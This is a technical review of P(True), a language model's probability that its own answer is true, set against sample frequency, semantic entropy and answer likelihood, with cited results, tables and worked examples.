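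Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of choice by sampling several answers to each question, having the model pick the best one, and comparing the accuracy of its picks with that of randomly chosen answers. Across 14 models and four kinds of task, they found a statistically significant improvement in only 2 of 56 comparisons. Both were on TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 53.2 to 56.4 per cent for Llama 2 70B and from 67.1 to 69.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models named a choice instead of giving a P(True), but scoring each answer separately made little difference.

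There are two reasons to treat this result with caution. Jiang and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, and when all of a model's answers agree, even a perfect judge can't improve on a random pick. They also counted an invalid choice as if the model had picked its worst answer. Their figures still give some support to the 2022 trend, because larger models tended to benefit more. Among the Llama 2 base models on TriviaQA, choosing lowered accuracy by 16.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, but raised it by 1.4 points for the 13-billion model and 3.2 points for the 70-billion model.

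Song and colleagues come closest to a proper test of the 2022 claim, because all their main experiments use base models, from seven families. They sampled 128 answers to each question, and one of their scoring methods uses the probability of "Correct", which is P(True) with a different word. They call the improvement in accuracy from filtering the answers the generation-verification gap, and they also calculate a relative gap, which divides that improvement by the largest improvement possible. Raising accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent gives a gap of 10 points and a relative gap of 20 per cent, while raising it from 90 to 93 per cent gives a gap of 3 points but a relative gap of 30 per cent.

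On maths problems, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, at least when the model reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 1 to 10. The plain gap showed no such trend, so whether verification gains an advantage with scale depends on the measure used. The probability of "Correct" was less reliable than scores given after reasoning, and sometimes gave no improvement even for models with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

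The kind of task mattered even more. On trivia questions from Natural Questions, filtering by the probability of "Correct" raised the accuracy of Qwen 2 models by less than one percentage point at every size, including the 72-billion-parameter model, which got 41 per cent right. Song and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a model that hasn't learned a fact has nothing to check an answer against. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen 2 model solved 9 per cent, and filtering added 17 percentage points. The smaller models gained nothing, apparently because checking a sudoku grid, though easy in principle, is hard for a small language model.

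### Recognising a fact and recognising one's own mistake

The trivia result seems to conflict with a finding by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) in *The Future of Facts* that models learn to verify facts before they can produce them. The researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a substance that cures a made-up disease. Each model reached a stage where it could tell whether a statement of a fact was true but couldn't yet answer a question about it. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the earlier facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly.

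Commercial models showed a similar pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score about half the time. It accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of incorrect ones, an average of 84 per cent. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the 84 per cent isn't directly comparable with the share of final scores it got right. Rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 100, the 84 becomes 68, which is still well above 50.

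The two papers' results probably conflict because the models were judging different things. Davidson and colleagues supplied both the true and the false statements, whereas Song and colleagues used answers the model had sampled. Recognising the right answer doesn't help if the model never samples it, and the model is likely to judge its own mistakes plausible. Davidson and colleagues also found that models trained on a new version of a fact gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the new and the old one as true. P(True) could therefore be high for an outdated answer.

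The evidence for long solutions is mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models attempted difficult maths problems and then checked each step of their own work. They agreed with human markers on a larger share of steps than they had got right, so they did better than a judge that called every step correct, which would agree with the markers only on the steps that were right. However, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports little benefit from self-verification on any of its tasks. Models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and they were often more useful as judges of models from other families.

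Getting better at answering doesn't always make a model a better judge of its answers. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, give the example of ChatGPT, which answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In their tests, GPT-4's judgements agreed with its answers 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to solve problems did not bring a matching improvement in judging their own solutions, although training them only to judge did improve their solutions. This result concerns further training rather than the size of a base model, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2022 trend, but it does make it unsafe to assume that each new, more capable model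 will also have a better P(True).

### P(True) in 2025 and 2026 models

Recent tests of P(True) have had weaker results than the original ones. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports that P(True) had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables, barely better than guessing. For the Gemini model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.51, while verbalized confidence had 0.81. The model evidently had some information about which answers were right, but P(True) did not capture it.

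The effect of size is also less clear than it was in 2022. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compares five models, including Ministral 3 with 3 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. With the best self-evaluation method for each model and dataset, ranking quality did not vary systematically with size. The models come from different developers and had different training, and the best method is not always P(True), so these differences could hide the earlier trend. Still, someone choosing a model today faces similar differences between models, and can't count on a larger one to rank its answers better.

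*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) gives more support to the idea that pretraining is enough for self-evaluation. It reports that base models could largely predict how an outside judge would score their open-ended answers before any training to do so, and that 160 examples were enough to improve the predictions. The two models tested were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the judge was another language model. Predicting the judge's scores is related to estimating P(True), but a model could do it well by learning which kinds of answers the judge scores highly, even where those scores are wrong.

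## Showing the model several of its own answers

In the basic form of P(True), the model sees only one proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a version with comparison samples, which are other answers from the same model. They sampled five answers to each question at temperature 1, listed them in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asked the model whether a particular one of them was true.

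The example is again the question about the third president. The five samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and the prompt gives Monroe as the "possible answer". A good P(True) would be close to 0 for Monroe and close to 1 for Jefferson. The sample frequencies, 0.2 for Monroe and 0.4 for Jefferson, rank the two answers correctly, but neither is close to those values.

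### Larger gains on short answers

When Kadavath and colleagues added the list to their fixed prompt, P(True) improved considerably on all three short-answer tasks, but less on the long answers of GSM8k and HumanEval. Combining the list with 20 solved examples gave the best Brier score on every task.

The fixed prompt still seemed to be the better filter for long answers. This doesn't have to conflict with the Brier scores, because accuracy above a threshold doesn't measure how many answers pass it. Suppose 10 answers pass with one prompt and 9 are right, while 100 pass with another and 80 are right. The first prompt has the higher accuracy, but the second finds many more right answers and could easily have the better Brier score.

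Kadavath and colleagues report results for the fixed prompt with and without the list, but they report results for 20 solved examples only with the list. So we can't tell from their results whether the list still helps a model that has already seen many solved examples.

### Frequency or comparison

There are at least two explanations for the improvement. One is that the list shows how often the model gives each answer, which a single sample can't show. This is useful because wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from a base model with 30 billion parameters. The ten samples contained 1.89 different meanings on average when the model's main answer was right, and 3.89 when it was wrong.

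The other explanation is that seeing the alternatives leads the model to compare the answers themselves. A model that finds "James Monroe" plausible in isolation may judge it less plausible next to "Thomas Jefferson". The right answer only has to appear once for this to work.

Kadavath and colleagues print their fixed prompt in full, and its six solved examples favour the first explanation:

| Question | Proposed answer | Times in the list | Other ideas in the list | Verdict given |
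|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third US president | James Monroe | 1 | Thomas Jefferson (twice), Jefferson, George Washington | False |
| 33 + 4 | 37 | 3 | 40, 36 | True |
| Missing word in a sentence about shopping | grocery | 3 | store, refrigerator | True |
| A celebrated civil rights leader | Martin Luther King | 3 | Gandhi, Barack Obama | True |
| 33 × 849 | 28347 | 1 | Four other numbers | False |
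| Missing word in a sentence about a shot that "went swish" | gun | 1 | bullet, arrow, basketball, rifle | False |

In the prompt's six questions, every answer with the verdict "True" appears three times out of five, and every answer with the verdict "False" appears once. A model could get all six right by counting, without knowing any history or arithmetic, so it can learn from the prompt that frequent answers are true. The version without the list uses the same questions and verdicts but shows no counts. The measured benefit of the list therefore includes whatever the models learned from this pattern.

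This observation about the printed prompt doesn't prove that the models relied on counting. It also applies less to the prompts with 20 examples, because Kadavath and colleagues drew those examples at random from the test set. Some frequent answers in such a sample will be wrong, so the examples should show a weaker link between frequency and truth, closer to the real one.

The smaller gains on long answers fit the frequency explanation too. Two correct solutions to a maths problem rarely use the same words, so repetition is harder to see. For programs, agreement between samples may not be a sign of correctness. In a separate experiment, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and used their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, to predict which questions a model could answer. On HumanEval, this worked less well for larger models, which often wrote a diverse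 set of correct programs. But the comparison explanation also predicts smaller gains on long answers, since five long solutions are harder to compare than five names.

### Tests that could separate the two

The most direct test would keep the same alternatives but change how often each one appears. For example, a researcher could list Monroe three times and Jefferson once. If P(True) for Monroe went up, the model would be responding to frequency. The researcher could also remove duplicates so that each answer appears once. If the list still helped as much, comparison would be the better explanation.

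A third test, which needs no altered lists, is whether P(True) still ranks right answers above wrong ones when they appear equally often, say three times out of five. If it does, P(True) contains information that counting repeats can't provide.

The published experiments described here list the answers as the model sampled them, without altering the counts, but one compares P(True) with frequency alone. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked PaLM, a large language model from Google, a set of questions. For each question they took the greedy answer, which is the one the model gives when the program always picks the most likely token, and drew ten more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They scored the greedy answer both by the share of the ten samples that matched it and by P(True), with the ten samples listed in the prompt.

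| Measure | Question set | Sample frequency | P(True) with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Natural Questions | 0.830 | 0.712 |
| AUROC | TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.740 |
| ECE | Natural Questions | 0.103 | 0.242 |
| ECE | TriviaQA | 0.052 | 0.199 |
| Share of questions answerable at 80% accuracy | Natural Questions | 45.4% | 9.0% |
| Share of questions answerable at 80% accuracy | TriviaQA | 88.1% | 81.8% |

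Counting how often an answer appeared among the samples worked better than P(True) on every measure, sometimes by a wide margin. On Natural Questions, a system that had to get 80 per cent of its answers right could answer 45.4 per cent of the questions using frequency, but only 9 per cent using P(True). Counting over just three samples gave an AUROC of 0.789, well above that of P(True) with all ten samples in the prompt.

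So the frequency of answers in the list is more than enough to explain PaLM's P(True), though the model may also have compared the answers. PaLM made poor use of the information in the list. Cole and colleagues didn't report P(True) without the list, so we can't tell from their figures how much it helped. They also say they spent little effort tuning their prompts, and a better prompt might have reduced the difference.

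### Semantic entropy against P(True)

Cole and colleagues counted exact matches, after removing capitals and punctuation. This works for names and dates, but "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" would count as different answers. Kuhn and colleagues developed semantic entropy to solve this problem. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other.
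3. The program adds up the probability of each group and computes the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

In the simplest variant, p(group) is the share of samples in the group. The score is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. For example, the first list in the fixed prompt contains Thomas Jefferson twice, Jefferson once, Monroe once and Washington once. If every wording counts separately, the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.33. If the three Jeffersons form one group, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.95.

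Kuhn and colleagues compared semantic entropy with P(True) on OPT, a family of base models with up to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, which contains questions about a supplied passage. Simply counting the different meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. P(True) did so much worse than semantic entropy that they left it out of one chart to avoid stretching the scale. But they gave P(True) 10 solved examples instead of 20, because of limited computing power, and their largest model was smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model from 2022.

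Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They tested six instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and maths. The models answered in full sentences. For P(True), the prompt listed ten sampled answers, asked about the model's best answer, and included up to 20 solved examples. The average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.698 for P(True).

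P(True) was barely ahead of ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning and averaged 0.691. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, while semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that P(True) might become more competitive in very capable models. The largest model they tested in this experiment was Llama 2 Chat 70B, so P(True) is quite possibly closer to semantic entropy today.

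They also tested GPT-4 on 150 factual claims from biographies it had written, 45 of which were wrong. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim might answer and had GPT-4 answer them. The P(True) prompt listed these new answers and asked whether the original claim was true. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, so they asked ten times and used the share of "yes" replies instead. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC, but when the fifth of the claims that looked least reliable was withheld, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate under P(True).

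These comparisons favour semantic entropy in one respect, because they judge only one answer to each question. Semantic entropy gives one score to the question, while P(True) gives a score to each answer. For the list with Monroe and Jefferson, semantic entropy is 0.95 whichever of the two the system submits. A system therefore can't use semantic entropy to choose which of its answers to keep, and in this respect it resembles P(IK) more than P(True).

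More recent figures are less one-sided, though they measure calibration instead of ranking. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports ECEs for three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of the scores it compares with P(True) is labelled "SC", presumably for self-consistency, or agreement between samples. SC was better on Natural Questions, with ECEs of 0.20 to 0.25 against 0.33 to 0.44 for P(True). On SciQ, a set of science questions, P(True) was better for all three models, at 0.15 to 0.18 against 0.21 to 0.44. If SC stands for agreement, these results show that the share of samples that agree isn't automatically a calibrated probability.

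### When the most frequent answer is wrong

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" five times, giving Sydney four times and the correct answer, Canberra, once. The sample frequency of Sydney is 0.8. The semantic entropy is 0.50, so the model's most frequent answer looks much more reliable here than on the question about the third president, where it was right. If the model has learned from the fixed prompt that frequent answers are true, it will also give Sydney a high P(True) and Canberra a low one.

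The list could even make P(True) less accurate. If the model were shown only "Sydney", it might give it a P(True) of 0.4, because many texts say that Sydney is not the capital. Four copies of the same mistake could raise that score. But if the comparison explanation is right, the single "Canberra" might be enough to lead the model to the correct answer. Questions like this one could therefore help distinguish the two explanations, and researchers could find them in existing data.

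Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy doesn't catch such errors. They designed it to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another run may give a different one. A misconception that the model learned from its training data produces the same wrong answer each time. They take the method's strong results as a sign that confabulations were a large share of the errors in their tests. That share may differ for other models and kinds of question.

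Frequency can also be too low for correct answers when a question has many of them. A model asked five times for a composite number might say 4, 15, 28, 60 and 91. All five are correct, but each has a frequency of only 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 1.61, the highest possible for five samples. In a milder case from the fixed prompt, Gandhi would be a reasonable answer to the question about a civil rights leader, but he appears only once, and following the prompt's pattern would mean labelling that answer "False".

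### P(True) as a weight in a vote

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the model answers a question several times and the system submits the most common answer. Kadavath and colleagues note that showing the model its samples is somewhat reminiscent of this, except that the model sees the samples itself instead of an outside program counting them.

P(True) can be combined with voting by giving each sample a vote equal to its score instead of 1. Suppose a model names Monroe in three samples and Jefferson in two. Monroe wins a plain vote by 3 to 2. If P(True) is 0.3 for Monroe and 0.8 for Jefferson, the totals are 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so Jefferson wins. Weighting can therefore reject a wrong answer that a plain vote would select because it is the most common.

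Weighting votes by P(True) can change the result only if P(True) differs between answers to the same question. Showing the model a list of its own answers can also lead to double counting, because P(True) may reflect how often an answer appears in the list. Suppose P(True) simply equals an answer's share of the list, and three of five samples say Monroe while two say Jefferson. Monroe would get 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and Jefferson 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. In general, an answer that appears k times in n samples would get a total of k² ÷ n. This ranks the answers in the same order as k, so the weighted vote would have the same winner as the plain one, but with a larger share of the vote. Using P(True) from the single-answer prompt avoids this double counting but loses any benefit of comparison.

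In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, models rarely did better than chance when choosing among their own answers, which gives some reason to doubt that P(True) makes a good weight. A weighted vote is still less risky than letting the model pick, because the vote counts decide most questions even if the weights carry little information.

### What the list costs

Comparison samples make P(True) more expensive in two ways, because the model has to write the extra answers and then read all of them. The table uses the same invented sizes as before, a question of 15 tokens and a true/false prompt that adds 30, with 5 more tokens to introduce the list:

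| | Answers of 3 tokens | Answers of 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens to write, four more answers | 12 | 3,200 |
| Tokens to read, one answer and no list | 48 | 845 |
| Tokens to read, with a list of five | 68 | 4,850 |
| Tokens to read, with a list of five and 20 solved examples | about 1,400 | about 102,000 |

For short answers, adding the list takes little computation. Most of the computation goes to processing the solved examples, since each needs its own list, but caching removes much of this computation if the examples are the same for every question. Long answers make the prompt much longer, and Farquhar and colleagues sometimes had to use fewer than 20 examples to fit it into the model's context.

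Counting needs the same samples but no second prompt. Semantic entropy doesn't need a second prompt either, but a second model has to compare the answers, which takes up to 45 pairs for ten samples. Kuhn and colleagues found that this took little compute compared with the sampling, because their second model was small and most answers fell into a few groups. Once the samples have been generated, a frequency score therefore takes almost no extra compute, and on short factual questions it has usually ranked answers better than P(True) with the list.

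## How P(True) relates to the likelihood of the answer

Sample frequency is an estimate of something the model already computes. If a model gives the exact text "Thomas Jefferson" a probability of 0.35, about 35 of 100 samples at a temperature of 1 will consist of that text. Answer likelihood comes from the same run that produced the answer, so P(True), which needs a second run, has to do better than this to be worth its cost. The two scores are

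answer likelihood = p(answer | question)

P(True) = p("True" | question, answer)

where the vertical bar means "given". In the first, the answer is what the model predicts. In the second, the answer is part of the prompt and the model predicts a verdict on it. The likelihoods of all possible answers to a question add up to 1, so one answer can only gain at the expense of others. P(True) has no such limit, because each answer gets its own prompt. A model could give "True" a probability of 0.9 for Jefferson and also 0.9 for Monroe.

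### One meaning in several wordings

Suppose a model gives "Thomas Jefferson" a probability of 0.35, "Jefferson" 0.30 and "President Jefferson" 0.05. The most likely text has a probability of 0.35, but the model names Jefferson 70 per cent of the time. For another question, suppose the model gives "1912" a probability of 0.50 and hardly ever words that answer differently. The year looks like the safer answer if we compare single texts (0.50 against 0.35), but not if we add up the probabilities of all the texts with the same meaning (0.50 against 0.70).

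A good P(True) would be about 0.70 for all three ways of naming Jefferson. In practice, the wording probably affects the verdict too. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had five instruction-tuned models state their confidence in supplied answers to TriviaQA questions, where an answer often has several accepted spellings. When the dataset's main spelling differed from the first listed alternative, the models gave the main spelling 0.15 more confidence on average, although both were correct. The main spelling was also more familiar, matching the model's own correct answer 77 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for the alternative. The study measured verbalized confidence, but P(True) also depends on a judgement of a given text, so it may well favour familiar wordings too.

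Nobody can add up the likelihoods of every wording of an answer, because there is no complete list of wordings. Cole and colleagues call this sum intractable and recommend sampling instead. They also point out that the settings used to generate text, such as a lower temperature or a rule that excludes unlikely tokens, change how often an answer appears without changing its likelihood score.

Despite these problems, likelihood did well in their experiments with PaLM. Its AUROC was 0.843 on Natural Questions and 0.826 on TriviaQA, well above P(True) with a list of samples. On Natural Questions it ranked answers slightly better than sample frequency did. Each prompt began with four solved examples, which probably taught PaLM to answer in one short format. If so, most of the probability of each meaning was on a single text, and other wordings had little to add.

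### What length does to the score

An answer of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a likelihood of 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. Averaging the log-probabilities and converting back gives 0.9. The first figure makes almost any long answer look doubtful, because every token is another chance for the model to have phrased things differently. The second figure has the opposite problem, which a comparison with another invented answer makes clear:

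| Twenty-token answer | Summed likelihood | Averaged likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Every token at 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

If the one unlikely token in the second answer is the president's surname, the model has assigned a low probability to the only fact in the sentence. The average barely changes, because the other nineteen tokens are likely. But the unlikely token could also be a harmless word such as "incidentally", and neither formula distinguishes the two cases.

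P(True) is the probability of one token, however long the answer is, so calculating it doesn't involve multiplying the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. Long answers cause a different problem, because a single verdict has to cover every claim in the text.

### When the two numbers should agree

Suppose that a question has exactly one right answer, and let b(m) be the probability that meaning m is right, given everything the model has learned. A good judge would report this probability:

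P(True | question, m) = b(m)

Now add up the likelihoods of all the wordings of m to get P(m | question), the share of samples that have this meaning. Sampling is calibrated if meanings that the model gives 70 per cent of the time are right 70 per cent of the time, and so on for every other share. In the ideal case this holds for each question, so that

P(m | question) = b(m)

and the two scores are equal. For Jefferson, both would be 0.70. Under these conditions P(True) adds no information to the likelihood of the meaning, although it may be a cheaper way to get the number than drawing many samples.

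Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give some reason to think that base models come close to this. They found that base models were well calibrated over the meanings of their sampled answers to open questions, although pretraining only rewards predicting tokens. They theorise that this happens when a model can easily predict the distribution of its answers' meanings before it starts to write. They therefore predicted that calibration would fail when the model reasons step by step first, and their experiments confirmed this. A model that has only read a long maths problem may have no good estimate of which answer it will reach. They also found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning breaks the calibration.

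The assumption of one right answer can also fail. If we add up a good P(True) over every distinct answer to a question, we get the expected number of right answers:

Σ P(True | question, m) = expected number of right answers

The sum of P(True) over all possible answers should be 1 when the question is who the third president was, since only one answer is right. There are 74 composite numbers between 1 and 100, so if the model is asked to name one, the sum should be 74, with P(True) close to 1 for each right answer. The likelihoods of all the answers still add up to 1, so the right answers have an average likelihood of less than 0.014. A low likelihood here means only that the model had many good options. For a question with a false premise, such as who was king of the United States in 1805, the sum of P(True) should be 0, but the likelihoods still add up to 1.

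More ordinary questions have this problem too. Kadavath and colleagues mention "specializations", where one answer is a more detailed version of another. If someone asks where Jefferson lived, "Virginia" and "Monticello" are both right but have different meanings.

The sum is also a quick test of a set of scores. If a model gives P(True) values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 to three different people as the third president, the values sum to 1.9. At most one of the three answers can be right, so some of the scores must be too high.

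Even when a question has one right answer, an answer's likelihood can differ from its chance of being correct, because likelihood follows what people write. A model may often name Sydney as the capital of Australia and still reject the claim when asked about it directly. Sampling settings also change the likelihood. At a temperature of 0, the model names Jefferson every time, but a good P(True) stays at 0.70. P(True) is most useful in cases like these, where it should differ from the likelihood.

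### Loss and entropy as baselines in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues also tested three signals based on the likelihood of the model's answers. They describe these signals as separating right answers from wrong ones without being calibrated.

The simplest measure was the loss on the answer the model writes at a temperature of 0, averaged over its tokens. This is the length-averaged log-likelihood with the sign reversed. On TriviaQA, correct answers tended to have a lower loss. On HumanEval, the model did badly on all the problems where the loss was high. The loss was averaged rather than summed because harder programming problems need longer programs, so a sum would partly measure length. This is a good reason if the aim is to study what models know, but someone who only wants to find likely failures might find length a useful sign of difficulty.

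The second signal was the entropy of the answers, estimated from 200 samples per question:

H = average over samples of −log p(answer | question)

Each term is a negative summed log-likelihood, so the entropy is high when the model assigns a low probability to each of its own samples. Entropy helped separate the questions the largest model got right from those it got wrong, but its AUROC on HumanEval fell as the models grew.

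The formula shows how a variety of correct programs can cause this. A model that writes 100 different correct programs equally often has an entropy of log 100, or about 4.6, while a weaker model that writes the same wrong program every time has an entropy of 0. The problem of divided wordings is much larger here because there are so many ways to write a program. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy is not a robust sign of whether a model knows an answer, especially as models get larger.

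The third signal was the average loss over 30 samples placed together in one context. If the samples repeat each other, the later ones are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so the loss is low. This signal worked on TriviaQA, but on HumanEval it also got worse as models got larger.

These results don't directly show how much better or worse P(True) is, because entropy and the combined loss score a question, whereas P(True) scores an individual answer. In the HumanEval size trends, a problem counted as one the model could solve if ten samples were more likely than not to include a working program. That is a more lenient standard than whether one particular program works.

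### Five small models on two benchmarks

Phalod directly compared P(True) with both forms of likelihood. He tested five models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions from ARC-Challenge (a set of difficult science questions) and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

He scored the text of every option, then applied the softmax to the scores to get confidences that add up to 1. These confidences depend on whether the likelihood is averaged over tokens or summed. Suppose four options of five tokens each have average token probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. With averaged likelihood, the first option gets 0.9 ÷ 2.4, or 0.38. With summed likelihood it gets 0.83, because summing over five tokens raises each average to the fifth power, which increases the ratios between the options.

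The option with the highest averaged likelihood became the model's answer. The same model then judged that answer in a true/false prompt, and Phalod computed the normalised P(True). He used two versions of this prompt, a default one and one that presents the task as an audit. The AUROCs for the default prompt were:

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | P(True) | Averaged likelihood | Summed likelihood |
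|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 60.2% | 0.886 | 0.555 | 0.753 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-1.5B | 49.2% | 0.765 | 0.557 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.759 | 0.547 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama | 27.9% | 0.525 | 0.484 | 0.537 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 27.8% | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.533 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 52.9% | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-1.5B | 43.9% | 0.548 | 0.611 | 0.634 |
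| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 46.8% | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.659 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama | 26.5% | 0.363 | 0.562 | 0.503 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 40.1% | 0.494 | 0.614 | 0.578 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) ranked the answers of Phi-2 and both Qwen models far better than averaged likelihood did. For Qwen-7B, its AUROC was 0.33 higher, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.29 to 0.37. On TruthfulQA, P(True) was clearly better than averaged likelihood only for Qwen-7B, by 0.07. Summed likelihood had a higher AUROC than P(True) for every model on that benchmark.

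The audit prompt changed the AUROC of P(True) by at most 0.026 on ARC-Challenge. On TruthfulQA, it raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, which moved P(True) from clearly behind averaged likelihood to slightly ahead of it. Qwen-7B's AUROC hardly changed on either benchmark.

AUROC gives a more flattering picture of P(True) than the other measures do. For Qwen-7B, these were the results with the default prompt:

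| Measure | Benchmark | P(True) | Averaged likelihood | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC (lower is better) | ARC-Challenge | 0.143 | 0.364 | 0.154 |
| AURC (lower is better) | TruthfulQA | 0.371 | 0.416 | 0.266 |
| Share answerable with at most 10% errors | ARC-Challenge | 46.3% | 0.9% | 33.4% |
| Share answerable with at most 10% errors | TruthfulQA | 0.3% | 0.4% | 11.8% |
| ECE (lower is better) | ARC-Challenge | 0.239 | 0.166 | 0.155 |
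| ECE (lower is better) | TruthfulQA | 0.351 | 0.123 | 0.252 |

On ARC-Challenge, a system that can tolerate one error in ten could answer almost half the questions using P(True), compared with a third using summed likelihood. But the AURCs are almost equal, and summed likelihood had the better one for Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B. P(True) also had the worst ECE of the three scores on both benchmarks, even though it ranked answers very well on ARC-Challenge. For Phi-2 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill, P(True) had the lowest ECE on both benchmarks, but only Phi-2's figures were low in absolute terms, at 0.064 and 0.073 compared with 0.34 for DeepSeek. Phi-2 is also the only base model of the five.

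### Why two of the models failed

TinyLlama answered 28 per cent of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, barely more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. A model that can't answer the questions has little knowledge to check its answers against. TinyLlama's ECE of 0.54 is consistent with an average P(True) of about 0.8, so it seems to have judged most of its answers true.

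P(True) has an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, which is worse than guessing. Reversing the score would give 0.637, better than averaged likelihood. Many of the wrong options in TruthfulQA repeat popular misconceptions, and a small model that has learned them would tend to give those options a higher P(True) than the correct ones. Reversing the score is justified only if labelled answers show that it tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

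DeepSeek-R1-Distill may have failed because of how Phalod measured P(True). It is a reasoning model, built to write out its thoughts before it gives a verdict, but Phalod read the probabilities of "True" and "False" at the first position of the reply. Normalising these two probabilities can hide that a model would start with something else, and Phalod doesn't report their total before normalising. He says that his experiments don't identify the cause. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning training makes a model a worse judge of its answers.

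### The answers the scores had to judge

Comparing P(True) with averaged likelihood is fair in that both were used to score the same answers. But those answers were selected using averaged likelihood, which worked poorly. Qwen-7B got 60 per cent of ARC-Challenge right this way. When Kim and Kang had the same model pick a letter, it got 93 per cent on SciQ and 79 per cent on a selection of MMLU questions. These are different questions and may be easier, so the figures are only a rough guide. They do suggest that the model would not have given many of the wrong answers in Phalod's experiment if it had simply been asked the questions.

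This helps P(True), because if the scoring rule picks a bad option due to the way it treats length, the model may easily recognise the option as wrong. In normal use the model judges answers it generated, which are harder for it to reject. Qwen-7B would therefore probably get an AUROC below 0.886 on its own free answers. Listing the options also removes one of P(True)'s theoretical advantages, because both forms of likelihood only had to compare the listed texts, not all the other possible wordings.

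The comparison with summed likelihood is less clean because Phalod tested it on the answers it selected, which were not always the ones P(True) judged. He doesn't report the accuracy of those answers, but his other figures imply a minimum. When Qwen-7B's ARC-Challenge answers were ranked by summed likelihood, 76.5 per cent of the top four fifths were right. Overall accuracy was therefore at least 61 per cent, even if all the remaining answers were wrong, and probably well above that. Summed likelihood thus started with better answers than P(True) did, which lowers its AURC regardless of how well it ranks them.

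On TruthfulQA the effect sometimes went the other way. For Qwen-1.5B, summed likelihood had a higher AUROC than P(True), 0.634 against 0.548. But when each system answered 80 per cent of the questions, the error rate was 58.9 per cent with summed likelihood and 54.5 per cent with P(True), apparently because the answers selected using summed likelihood were worse. The study doesn't compare the two methods on one fixed set of answers, which someone choosing between them would want to see.

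### Mistakes that answering and judging share

P(True) and answer likelihood come from the same network, so an error the network has learned can affect both. Suppose a model's training text often repeats the claim that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. The model is likely to give this as an answer, and for the same reason it is likely to give "True" a high probability when prompted to judge that answer. But if a model gets a sum wrong because it had to produce the result in one go, it may still detect that the last digit is wrong when it judges the result, and give "True" a low probability.

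A simple calculation shows how the mixture of errors could affect AUROC. The measure is an average over wrong answers, each compared with all the right ones. Suppose P(True) ranks slips below right answers 95 per cent of the time but can't distinguish learned falsehoods from truths at all, so that it ranks those correctly only half the time:

| Share of wrong answers that are learned falsehoods | AUROC |
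|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 |
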